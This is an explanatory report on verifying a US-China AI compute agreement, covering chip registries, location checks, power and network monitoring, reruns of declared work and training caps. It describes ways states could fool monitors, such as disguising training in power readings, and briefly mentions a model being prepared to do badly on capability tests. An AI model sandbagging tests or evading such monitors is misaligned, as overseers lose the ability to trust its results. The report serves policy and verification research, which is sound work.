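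To fool inspectors, OBON's suppliers also allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the labels off real Nvidia servers and stuck them onto dummies. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* adds that companies often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have an incentive to keep selling, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

Independent inspectors who chose chips at random would do much better. If 3% of the chips in a registry are not where they should be, an inspector who checks 100 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95). Random checks work for a registry built from sales records, because it includes the chips a cheat would want to hide, but they work poorly for a state's own declaration, because the state can leave those chips out.

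Whistleblowers can reveal things that records omit. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that senators passed a bill to pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The scheme is meant to enforce American export controls. A treaty would need something similar inside China, where informants would probably face a much greater risk.

### Chips that confirm their own location

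A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is. The server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

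The location check fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because another device near the server could then answer for the missing chip. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem. Owners of existing chips could also refuse the software update that would add the feature. Physical inspection has neither weakness, and inspectors could begin at once by counting chips and installing cameras to check that they stay in place. But inspection requires access to every site, while a location signal can keep the exact address private.

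American law is moving towards some form of location check. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced chips sent abroad carry a "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that location signals are only one of several options. Periodic audits would also satisfy the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which does not require them to be random or at short notice. In early December, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed.

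The industry's objections have weakened as well. Nvidia's trade association called chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for American government audits.

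That is useful experience for a bargain, but software that works against smugglers may not withstand a government. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that mechanisms able to resist secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though they think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if someone is already tracking them. American law would not put location checks on Huawei's chips, so China would have to add its own, and each side would have to trust that the other had not kept a copy of the keys.

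### What a declaration gives away

The most serious danger is that a rival could use the list of sites to plan an attack. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in consolidating chips because they are then easier to watch and disable if a state breaks the treaty. An earlier version of the passage, on the website If Anyone Builds It, refers to destroying them. Declaring the largest data centres probably adds little danger, because intelligence agencies are likely to know where they are already. The list would mainly reveal the locations of smaller and better hidden sites.

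For China, the serial numbers may be just as sensitive. American investigators could use them to work out who first bought each smuggled chip and close the route it took. China would have little reason to declare those chips unless it was promised that the register would not be used for export enforcement, or only a third party could see the numbers. Yet leaving smuggled chips out would remove perhaps a third of the country's compute from the declaration and make the balance almost useless.

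The United States would have far more to list. Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is there. Most of it belongs to private companies, and a detailed register would show their competitors how quickly each is expanding. Consolidation would also force the owners of small clusters to move their chips, although they could keep using them remotely. If the government took the chips outright, it would have to pay compensation.

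A state could start with a national total, then break it down by region or cluster size, and reveal exact sites later. The total exposes no targets, but a rival can test it only with the chip balance, which in the example could miss 300,000 chips. An early total is still useful because it commits the state to a number, and the state would have to explain the difference if its later list of sites added up to less.

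A state could also commit to the whole register without revealing it. It would publish a hash of each entry, which is a short code calculated from the entry and a secret random number. The code does not reveal the entry, but the state cannot change the entry later without producing a different code. Inspectors could choose a few codes at random and ask the state to reveal the entries behind them, keeping the rest secret until a later stage. This would prevent a state from rewriting its register after learning where inspectors planned to look, but it would not detect chips that the state never entered.

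The largest data centres are probably the best sites to name first, since they contain most of the chips and their locations are the least secret. Serial numbers and the locations of smaller sites could follow once the other state has accepted a limit of its own. The drawback of this delay is that the early lists leave out the chips a rival would find hardest to locate without help.

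## Giving monitors access to data centres

To show what its declared chips are doing, a state has to let another state or an international body observe them, through people or instruments. This is called monitoring access. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, July 2025) that satellites and intelligence can show roughly how much a rival is building but cannot reliably show what its data centres compute.

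Under most proposals, monitors would confirm that a data centre is running finished models for users and not training a new one. They would not have to confirm this for every chip at every moment. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator logs what its chips do, monitors check as much of the log as they can, and the state then shows that the unchecked time is too short for a forbidden training run.

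Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At the speeds assumed earlier, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft treaty's ban begins, needs about 694,000 chip-hours. If monitors confirm that 6.8 million chip-hours went to permitted work, the 400,000 left unconfirmed are too few for such a run. But if another 400,000 are unconfirmed the following month, the total of 800,000 is enough for a run spread over both months.

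Monitors must therefore either check more of the log or make sure that no half-trained model survives from one month to the next. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way to clear the machines. Monitors fill the memory and disks with random data, then check that all of it is there, which leaves no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

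### Power and network measurements

A meter on a chip's power cable reveals very little, because it measures only current, not data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples from a single Nvidia H200 running 17 AI models and 25 other programs. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways. A detector prepared with examples of other disguises caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a special rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, a drawback even if they go undetected.

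Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. Even if the rate held for busy chips, a data centre with a meter on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test also used one small model on one chip, while frontier training uses many thousands of chips together.

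This kind of detector needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording causes many obvious false alarms, but a corrupted one may make the detector miss training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson recommends that monitors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly test the detector with work they know to be training. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account from March 2026, similarly suggests temporary access to sample workloads. A meter therefore doesn't provide a fully outside measurement, because someone has to go into the data centre first to calibrate it.

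Power readings are a less precise guide to how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation varies with the kind of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, this limit was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. They showed that an operator could hide at least 41%. With further restrictions, including the right to rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. If these shares applied to the earlier data centre of 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take 28 days at 41% and 196 days at 5.9%.

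Network measurements can support a firmer claim if monitors also restrict the connection. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, but a group of chips that serves users only has to receive questions and send back answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. If such a group writes 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second, at four bytes each, it needs to send 400 kilobytes per second. At that rate, it would take 58 days to send one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight. The group could still train a model by itself, but it would need about 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

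Scher and Thiergart think that monitors could check a limit on communication with minor changes to existing technology, and that they would need physical access but no access to code. The limit would need regular revision as developers learn to train with less communication. Harack and colleagues estimate that monitoring equipment outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, tamper-detecting meters could report their readings remotely, but the readings could not confirm anything about the content of a computation.

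### Inspectors and cameras

Human monitors could start sooner, because the inspectors who count chips for the register could stay on. MIRI would also have them look for tampering and check the site's security, and they could confirm that the cabling matches what was declared. But they cannot tell what a running chip is computing by looking at it, so the most useful thing they can confirm about a chip's activity is that it is switched off.

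As a fallback, the draft treaty article on If Anyone Builds It requires owners to power off any chips whose activity the inspectorate cannot verify. Inspectors or other approved methods must then confirm that the chips stay off. This gives both governments a strong reason to help develop better verification methods, since 10,000 idle H100s represent about $310 million of hardware. It also gives each government a reason to claim that the other's data centres are unverifiable.

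Inspectors who visit a data centre can learn more than they need to, including its layout, what equipment it uses, who works there and what else is on the site. Harack and colleagues would not base an agreement on inspectors alone, because of these security problems and because people can be unreliable, but they value inspections as a separate check that governments can set up quickly. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful and argue that greater physical access can often replace missing technology. This seems right for counting chips and keeping them switched off. For chips that are running, it would probably mean letting inspectors see code, which is what owners most want to avoid.

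### Recording network traffic

A recording of the traffic entering and leaving a data centre could provide evidence of how it is used without showing monitors the contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that copies all the traffic, calculates hashes of it and adds the time. Hashes are the short codes that could also lock a chip register without revealing it. In Cankaya's version of the plan, monitors receive only the hashes. The owner keeps the traffic and must produce any portion the monitors later request.

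The hashes alone can show only that the owner has not altered the records since they were hashed. They expose almost nothing, but their timing could give information away, so Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes that the owner forward them in batches or at random times. For chips that serve users, the recorders could surround groups of a few hundred, where the traffic in and out includes users' questions and the answers. Training is harder to record because the important traffic runs over very fast internal links. This may be why the paper calls for pilot projects that begin with sites used only for inference.

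Similar equipment is already common outside AI. Deutsche Börse, Cankaya's example, uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. Cankaya thinks a system for data centres should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s, that means less than about $310 million, or ideally $31 million. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months. These figures are targets, and the design still needs engineering tests and trial attacks. Harack and colleagues, who describe a similar scheme, think many questions about its difficulty, cost and timing remain open.

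### Rerunning declared work

A trusted facility can find out what a recorded portion contains by running the same work again. The owner supplies the model, the code and the original inputs. The facility checks these against the earlier hashes and tests whether they produce the recorded output. A match is strong evidence that the declared work took place. But this also puts the owner's most valuable secrets at the greatest risk, because the model and its users' data have to enter a facility that the rival helps to control.

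Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build, maintain and guard together. Cankaya would instead put a small, isolated facility inside each monitored site, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form, but this creates more places to guard. Neither kind of facility exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that governments need to start early.

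Repeating an AI computation exactly is also technically difficult. Chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two runs by an honest operator can produce slightly different answers. Cankaya argues that an operator can solve this by recording the type of hardware, the software, the division of work between chips and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya's prototype reproduces these rounding differences for a small model with four billion weights.

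Monitors would need to rerun only a random sample of the work. The first two columns of the table come from Cankaya and assume that a check always exposes false work. The last column applies those figures to 100,000 H100s at the speeds assumed earlier.

| Checks without a problem | Largest false share (95% confidence) | Time for that share of the chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 10 days |
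| 300 | 0.99% | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 96 days |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.6 years |

As Cankaya points out, the number of checks needed for a given percentage does not grow with the amount of monitored compute. But the same percentage of a larger total is more computation. If the same 3,000 checks covered a million chips, 0.1% would be 1,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. A large country would therefore need more checks to enforce the same limit.

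Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the trusted facility unnecessary. They let an owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing the private data in it. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips could produce 3,000 proofs in less than seven hours. But frontier models are much larger, and the proofs cannot yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

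### Mechanisms built into chips

Chips already report their power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such readings to recognise training, and Kimpson reports that the method was 98% accurate across nine types of chip. In the hardest test, detection fell to 43%. A hostile government could also falsify the readings, because its own software delivers them.

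Some recent chips offer a stronger feature, confidential computing, which isolates a program even from the chip's owner and can confirm which program ran. In principle, it reveals less than any other way of checking a computation, because monitors learn only the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds it better suited to limited checks on single chips than to verifying a full frontier training run, at least until Nvidia extends it reliably to whole clusters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts it would be secure against every state.

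Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips. It could compare a chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips it communicates with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it. Getting new features into enough chips would take longer, and Harack and colleagues think it might require help from both Nvidia and Huawei. The most optimistic of the UN Board's experts estimated that developing hardware rival states could rely on would take two years and tens of millions of dollars. Others think it is impossible, so a treaty could hardly base a deadline on such estimates.

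### Making access bearable

Nuclear arms control offers a model for limiting what monitors learn. A warhead's radiation can reveal secrets about its design, so researchers built systems that analyse the radiation and give inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Cankaya applies the same idea to AI. The owner, the monitors and a third party each put a computer they trust into an isolated facility. All three computers receive the same records, and nothing leaves the facility unless their answers agree. The owner sees every outgoing message and can confirm it contains only what the two sides agreed to disclose.

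Under this arrangement, neither government would have to trust a processor that its rival built. The two governments would need to jointly inspect only simple parts, such as glass splitters that copy a light signal and links that carry data in one direction. Each side could take randomly chosen parts to a laboratory.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. A thousand such answers contain at most a thousand bits, which is far too few to steal a model with a trillion weights but more than enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Both governments would therefore have to approve the questions in advance. Cankaya also wants an agreed limit on technical faults, since a fault can carry a hidden signal.

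Inspectors would also face physical limits. Cankaya's sensors would send out only an alarm, and inspectors from different backgrounds would work in teams and watch each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends agreeing on a narrow set of claims to check and withholding model weights, customer data and everything unrelated. Amodo builds monitoring equipment and would benefit commercially if governments accepted this approach, but the principle is sound. Harack and colleagues advise a precaution that states can take without the other side's help, which is not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would be less threatening.

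### What remains unsolved

None of these methods covers a site that a state has not declared. Even at declared sites, the hardware is hard to trust. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can verify the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya adds that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. China would have reason to worry about Nvidia's security features, and the United States about Huawei's. A chip from a third country might not reassure either of them. Cankaya's three computers only reduce the problem, because each government still has to protect its own computer from a rival that controls the building.

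The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. Scher and Thiergart warn that agreements might eventually have to cover inference and the training that developers do after a model's main run. Monitors who could show only that chips were not doing a large training run would then be unable to verify compliance.

Estimates of when verification will be ready vary partly because people have different standards in mind. Harack and colleagues say that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps after only a few years. They assume hostile governments, sensitive military uses and training spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, but only with strong political will and far more intrusive inspections. They agree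 with Harack and colleagues that most of the technical methods need years of development.

A bargain that has to begin while the American lead is still six to eight months can rely only on inspectors, cameras, meters, limits on network connections and possibly some early traffic recorders. The first restraints should be ones that these measures can check, such as keeping certain chips switched off or on slow connections. A detailed rule about what developers may train would have to come later.

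### Offering access in portions

A state can trade access piece by piece more easily than a list of locations, because it can open one data centre without revealing anything about the rest. If the state later removes the monitors, what they learned about the site's work goes out of date, but the site's location remains useful to an enemy.

Suppose a state declares 40 large data centres and might cheat at any one of them, and that monitors catch 80% of violations at the sites they cover. The table combines these assumptions with the earlier condition for compliance, in which the largest safe step is 72 times the chance of detection.

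| Access | Chance of detection | Largest safe step |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Ten sites at random | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| All 40 sites | 0.8 | 57.6 |

Monitoring a single data centre can support almost no limits on capability, because the state can cheat elsewhere, and it can support none if the state knows in advance which site will be monitored. A single site is still useful as a trial, since engineers can measure false alarms on real workloads and both governments can find out whether the inspection rules protect their secrets. But it is too small a first step to test whether a state intends to keep its word.

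Random selection makes a sample much more useful. If a cheating state has to spread its work over three sites, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them is among the ten sampled. The state would have to accept that it could not choose the ten itself, and monitors would need equipment they could install quickly.

Traffic recorders offer another way to divide access. A state could install them at all 40 sites from the start but at first let monitors open records from only a few. The hashes would preserve the rest, so monitors could check those earlier months in a later stage. Anyone who cheated in the first stage would risk being caught in the third, but only if the bargain lasted that long.

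Military sites will probably be the hardest to include. The draft on If Anyone Builds It lets the inspectorate treat sites differently according to their sensitivity, and Harack and colleagues suggest researching monitored data centres in containers that a military could move to undisclosed locations. Both ideas might make an agreement easier to accept. Exempting a site completely would be much more dangerous, because a government that wanted to cheat would use that site, even if monitors covered the other 39 perfectly.

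## Capping training runs

In most proposals, the rule that data-centre monitors check is a training cap, an agreed limit on the total FLOP of a training run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they propose limiting computation instead. A numerical limit also leaves less room for conflicting interpretations. One precedent they cite is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

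### The size of frontier runs

A cap restrains a state only if its developers would otherwise exceed it. In July 2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though it labels the Claude figure speculative. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so Epoch sometimes estimates them from a model's test scores. For models whose training compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

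Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Another year at that rate would take the largest run from 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27. But growth may have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies are putting a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods, and that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models. The 5 × 10^26 figure is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the frontier, though it may be several times too low for late 2026.

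### From advance notice to a full halt

The mildest measure is advance notice, in which a state reports a large run before it begins but remains free to carry it out. The state gives up information but no capability. The Biden administration required American developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, although only to their own government. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that size by the start of 2027, few enough for officials to track individually. Under a bargain between rivals, the leading state would reveal when to expect a stronger model, and the trailing state would reveal how large a run its limited stock of chips can support.

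A ceiling above the frontier, say at 10^27 FLOP, would restrict no one at first, and the leading state would be the first to reach it. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could complete a 10^27 run in about 19 days, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. Epoch AI's *Publications* summarises an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of that capacity, so the same run would take about nine months there. China could probably accept such a ceiling long before its developers came near it. Monitoring would also be fairly simple, because a site would need about 80,000 H100s to break the ceiling within a year.

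A cap set at the size of the largest existing training run would stop the leading state's runs from growing while letting the trailing state's catch up. To set it, negotiators would need to know the size of that run, so the leading state would have to disclose it first. The cap would affect the leading state's developers unequally. If Epoch's estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute is right, a cap at Grok 4's level would have let Anthropic more than triple the size of its run. The leading state would also keep its larger stock of chips for experiments and for running models, so its progress would slow but not stop.

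Under a ceiling below the frontier, both states give up training runs that their developers could otherwise carry out. Existing models stay in use, which at first favours the state with better ones. But Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own draft. This could happen if Chinese developers used better methods to rebuild, within the cap, abilities that American developers had reached with much larger runs. Investors would lose too. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, though they could still earn money by running existing models.

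A full halt would forbid all new training, so monitors would no longer have to measure the size of a run. But developers could not retrain a model to fix a dangerous flaw, and harmless projects would stop too. The trailing state could not close the gap by training without breaking the agreement, and the leading state would lose the returns on its planned models. Scher and colleagues describe their draft as a halt, but in practice it is a very low ceiling, because it allows small runs and makes exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

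### Where proposals draw the line

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The table also includes the draft by Scher and colleagues and compares each threshold with Grok 4's training run.

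| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Size of Grok 4's run relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | International restrictions, with a yearly review of the threshold | 500,000 times |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 50,000 times |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may train | 5,000 times |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | Regulation | 500 times |
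| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibition | 500 times |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Further development depends on safety tests | 50 times |

Some of these thresholds trigger oversight and others trigger a ban, so they are not competing answers to the same question. Several proposals also have more than one tier. Bilge would prohibit all runs above 2.5 × 10^25, even in the joint laboratory, and Miotti and Wasil elsewhere propose that only a multinational consortium be allowed to train above 10^24.

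All the proposed thresholds are well below the compute used to train frontier models. PauseAI's, the highest, is less than half of what was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Miotti and Wasil's is so low that a single H100 could reach it in about 29 days, so enforcing it would require tracking individual chips. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and partly to leave a margin for better methods. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

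Other proposals start much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists two, one by Anthony Aguirre and one by Miotti, that would license or monitor runs from 10^25 FLOP and ban them above 10^27. Both also limit speed. Miotti's limit is 10^19 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would complete only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so the speed limit would restrict training long before the ban did. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow a 10^27 run in about 290 days at the same utilisation. A speed limit appeals to monitors because they can check it by counting chips and inspecting the links between them, without working out how long a run has lasted.

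### How a fixed cap weakens

The gains in training efficiency that make a hidden stock of chips more dangerous each year also loosen a cap. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run of C FLOP after t years achieves what would take

C × g^t

If training efficiency triples each year, a run capped at 10^24 FLOP will achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the same run will achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than the original GPT-4 run used. The last column shows how long it would take for a permitted run to match a run the size of Grok 4's that used today's methods.

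| Yearly gain | What a 10^24 run is worth after two years | Years until it matches 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10^24 | 9.0 |
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 5.7 |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.5 |
| 10× | 10^26 | 2.7 |
| 50× | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.6 |

Nobody knows which row is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of roughly 3× to 4× a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. It also warns that the data are sparse and that a flaw in an earlier paper by the same author may have inflated the rate by as much as nine times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches the highest figure by tracking the cheapest model at each level of ability, but its average depends on subjective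 weights. A negotiator should probably plan for about 10× and allow for an error of a factor of five in either direction.

A cap on training runs might slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period and could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scales. Much of the rest seems to depend on the size of the training run. In one of their comparisons, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If runs stop growing, these gains should stop growing too. However, the experiments used no more than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of a 10^24 cap, and Epoch's author thinks better data may explain most of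 the improvement.

Researchers could keep inventing under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations, checked how many would have been possible under various caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could leave a cap badly out of date with almost no warning.

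The size of cluster that monitors have to find shrinks at the same pace. If efficiency triples every year, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for undeclared clusters would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. With a tenfold yearly gain, it would have to fall that far in 14 months. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar also rises 49% a year. Combined with a threefold yearly efficiency gain, that would make a secret project about 20 times cheaper after two years.

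### What a limit on pre-training misses

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge dataset. Developers then improve the model further, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A cap on pre-training alone would not limit this later training. Scher and colleagues therefore count every kind of training, and add a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them free to download. The stricter limit would be hard to enforce, because an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in about 73 days. Negotiators would also need a rule for adding up successive runs, or a developer could improve a model through many small ones.

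A state can also get around the cap by using more computation when a model runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and some do better with more time. Barnett suggests that dangerous results might still require so much computation that only large, monitored clusters could produce them. That would help, but monitors would still have to find out what a finished model was working on. This way around the cap favours the leading state, which has more chips to use for each answer.

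Distillation, or copying from stronger models, favours the trailing state. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. That ratio may not hold at larger scales, since DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, but if it did, a run of 10^24 FLOP with a good teacher would match one of more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP without a teacher. Under a cap set below the frontier, stronger models to copy already exist. The cap could erode fastest while developers are catching up with the best existing model, then more slowly once they have nothing better to copy.

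The most serious gap is research by AI systems themselves. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If the model could do useful AI research, a state could use it to improve its methods quickly without starting a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to automate this kind of work relatively early. Developers had not fully done so by November 2026, when Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees. But a model can speed up research without replacing a researcher. A cap would still offer some protection if the best new methods can be shown to work only in large runs, because AI systems doing research could not carry out those runs either.

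### Lowering the cap

The obvious way to offset erosion is to lower the cap over time. With a threefold yearly gain, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years to remain as strict. With a tenfold gain, it would have to fall to 10^22, the level at which monitoring begins in Scher and colleagues' proposal, leaving no runs that developers could carry out with approval.

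Proposals differ on how often to revise the cap. Miotti and Wasil suggest a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, while other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise it every couple of months. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless both the United States and China accept it. Either government could therefore let the cap become less effective by refusing to lower it.

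*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more objective trigger for reducing the threshold: a model matching earlier performance with less compute. This would work for models that developers disclose, but a state that secretly discovered a better method would have a strong incentive to hide it, since reporting it would tighten the limit on its own runs. Monitors would also have to look for smaller clusters after each reduction.

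### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the research that would erode a cap. Their draft covers better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Barnett thinks a restraint needs some restrictions of this kind to last more than a few months.

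The burden would be uneven here as well. American companies would give up the experiments that keep them ahead. China might lose more from the limits on chips, because its manufacturers are still trying to catch up and a strict reading of the ban could prevent that. Its government would probably want an exception for copying technology that already exists elsewhere.

To check such a ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. A government would find it hard to move many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a different approach to AI, and a state that keeps inspectors out of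 its military data centres would be unlikely to admit them to a classified laboratory. If AI systems take over much of the research, inspectors will also learn less from interviews.

Training code offers some further evidence. For every run between 10^22 and 10^24, the draft would have American and Chinese inspectors at the site review all the code and training data to check that the developer uses only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Inspectors from either country could refuse permission for a run, so each government would be giving its rival a veto over its own medium-sized runs, a far larger concession than advance notice.

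### Testing what models can do

Tests of dangerous abilities could show when a cap has become too loose. Scher and colleagues would test models from the monitored band for this purpose, which seems the best use of the tests, since these runs are small and inspectors are already present. The tests are still crude. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a question's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a model as safe. A high score can also be hard to interpret, because a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

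To trust the results, each state would need to know that the tested model was the one its rival had trained, and that nobody had prepared it to do badly on the tests. Monitors would therefore need access to the model itself.

A test also comes too late to prevent a dangerous model, because the developer has to train the model first. Deleting it afterwards would not solve the problem because, as Barnett explains, ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that all of them are gone. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training is no longer enough, and monitors would have to watch every cluster that could run it.

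## Treaties and pauses that take effect on a condition

As soon as a cap below the frontier takes effect, the leading state has to give up some of its existing capability. Under some proposals, governments or companies instead promise restraint now but begin it only if a specified condition is met, and they choose that condition according to what they fear.

A government that fears pausing AI development unnecessarily can sign a conditional treaty, whose restraints take effect only when AI reaches a stated threshold of danger. A government or company that fears falling behind can offer a conditional pause, promising to stop only if its rivals verifiably stop too. One that fears deception can also refuse to stop until it can check on the others.

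The conditions about rivals and verification are hard to separate, because a promise to stop when rivals stop means little if nobody can tell whether they have. A state could rely on the danger condition alone, but it might then have to stop while its rival continued. A cautious party could insist on all three conditions, but then it might never stop. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all three would be met at once one time in eight.

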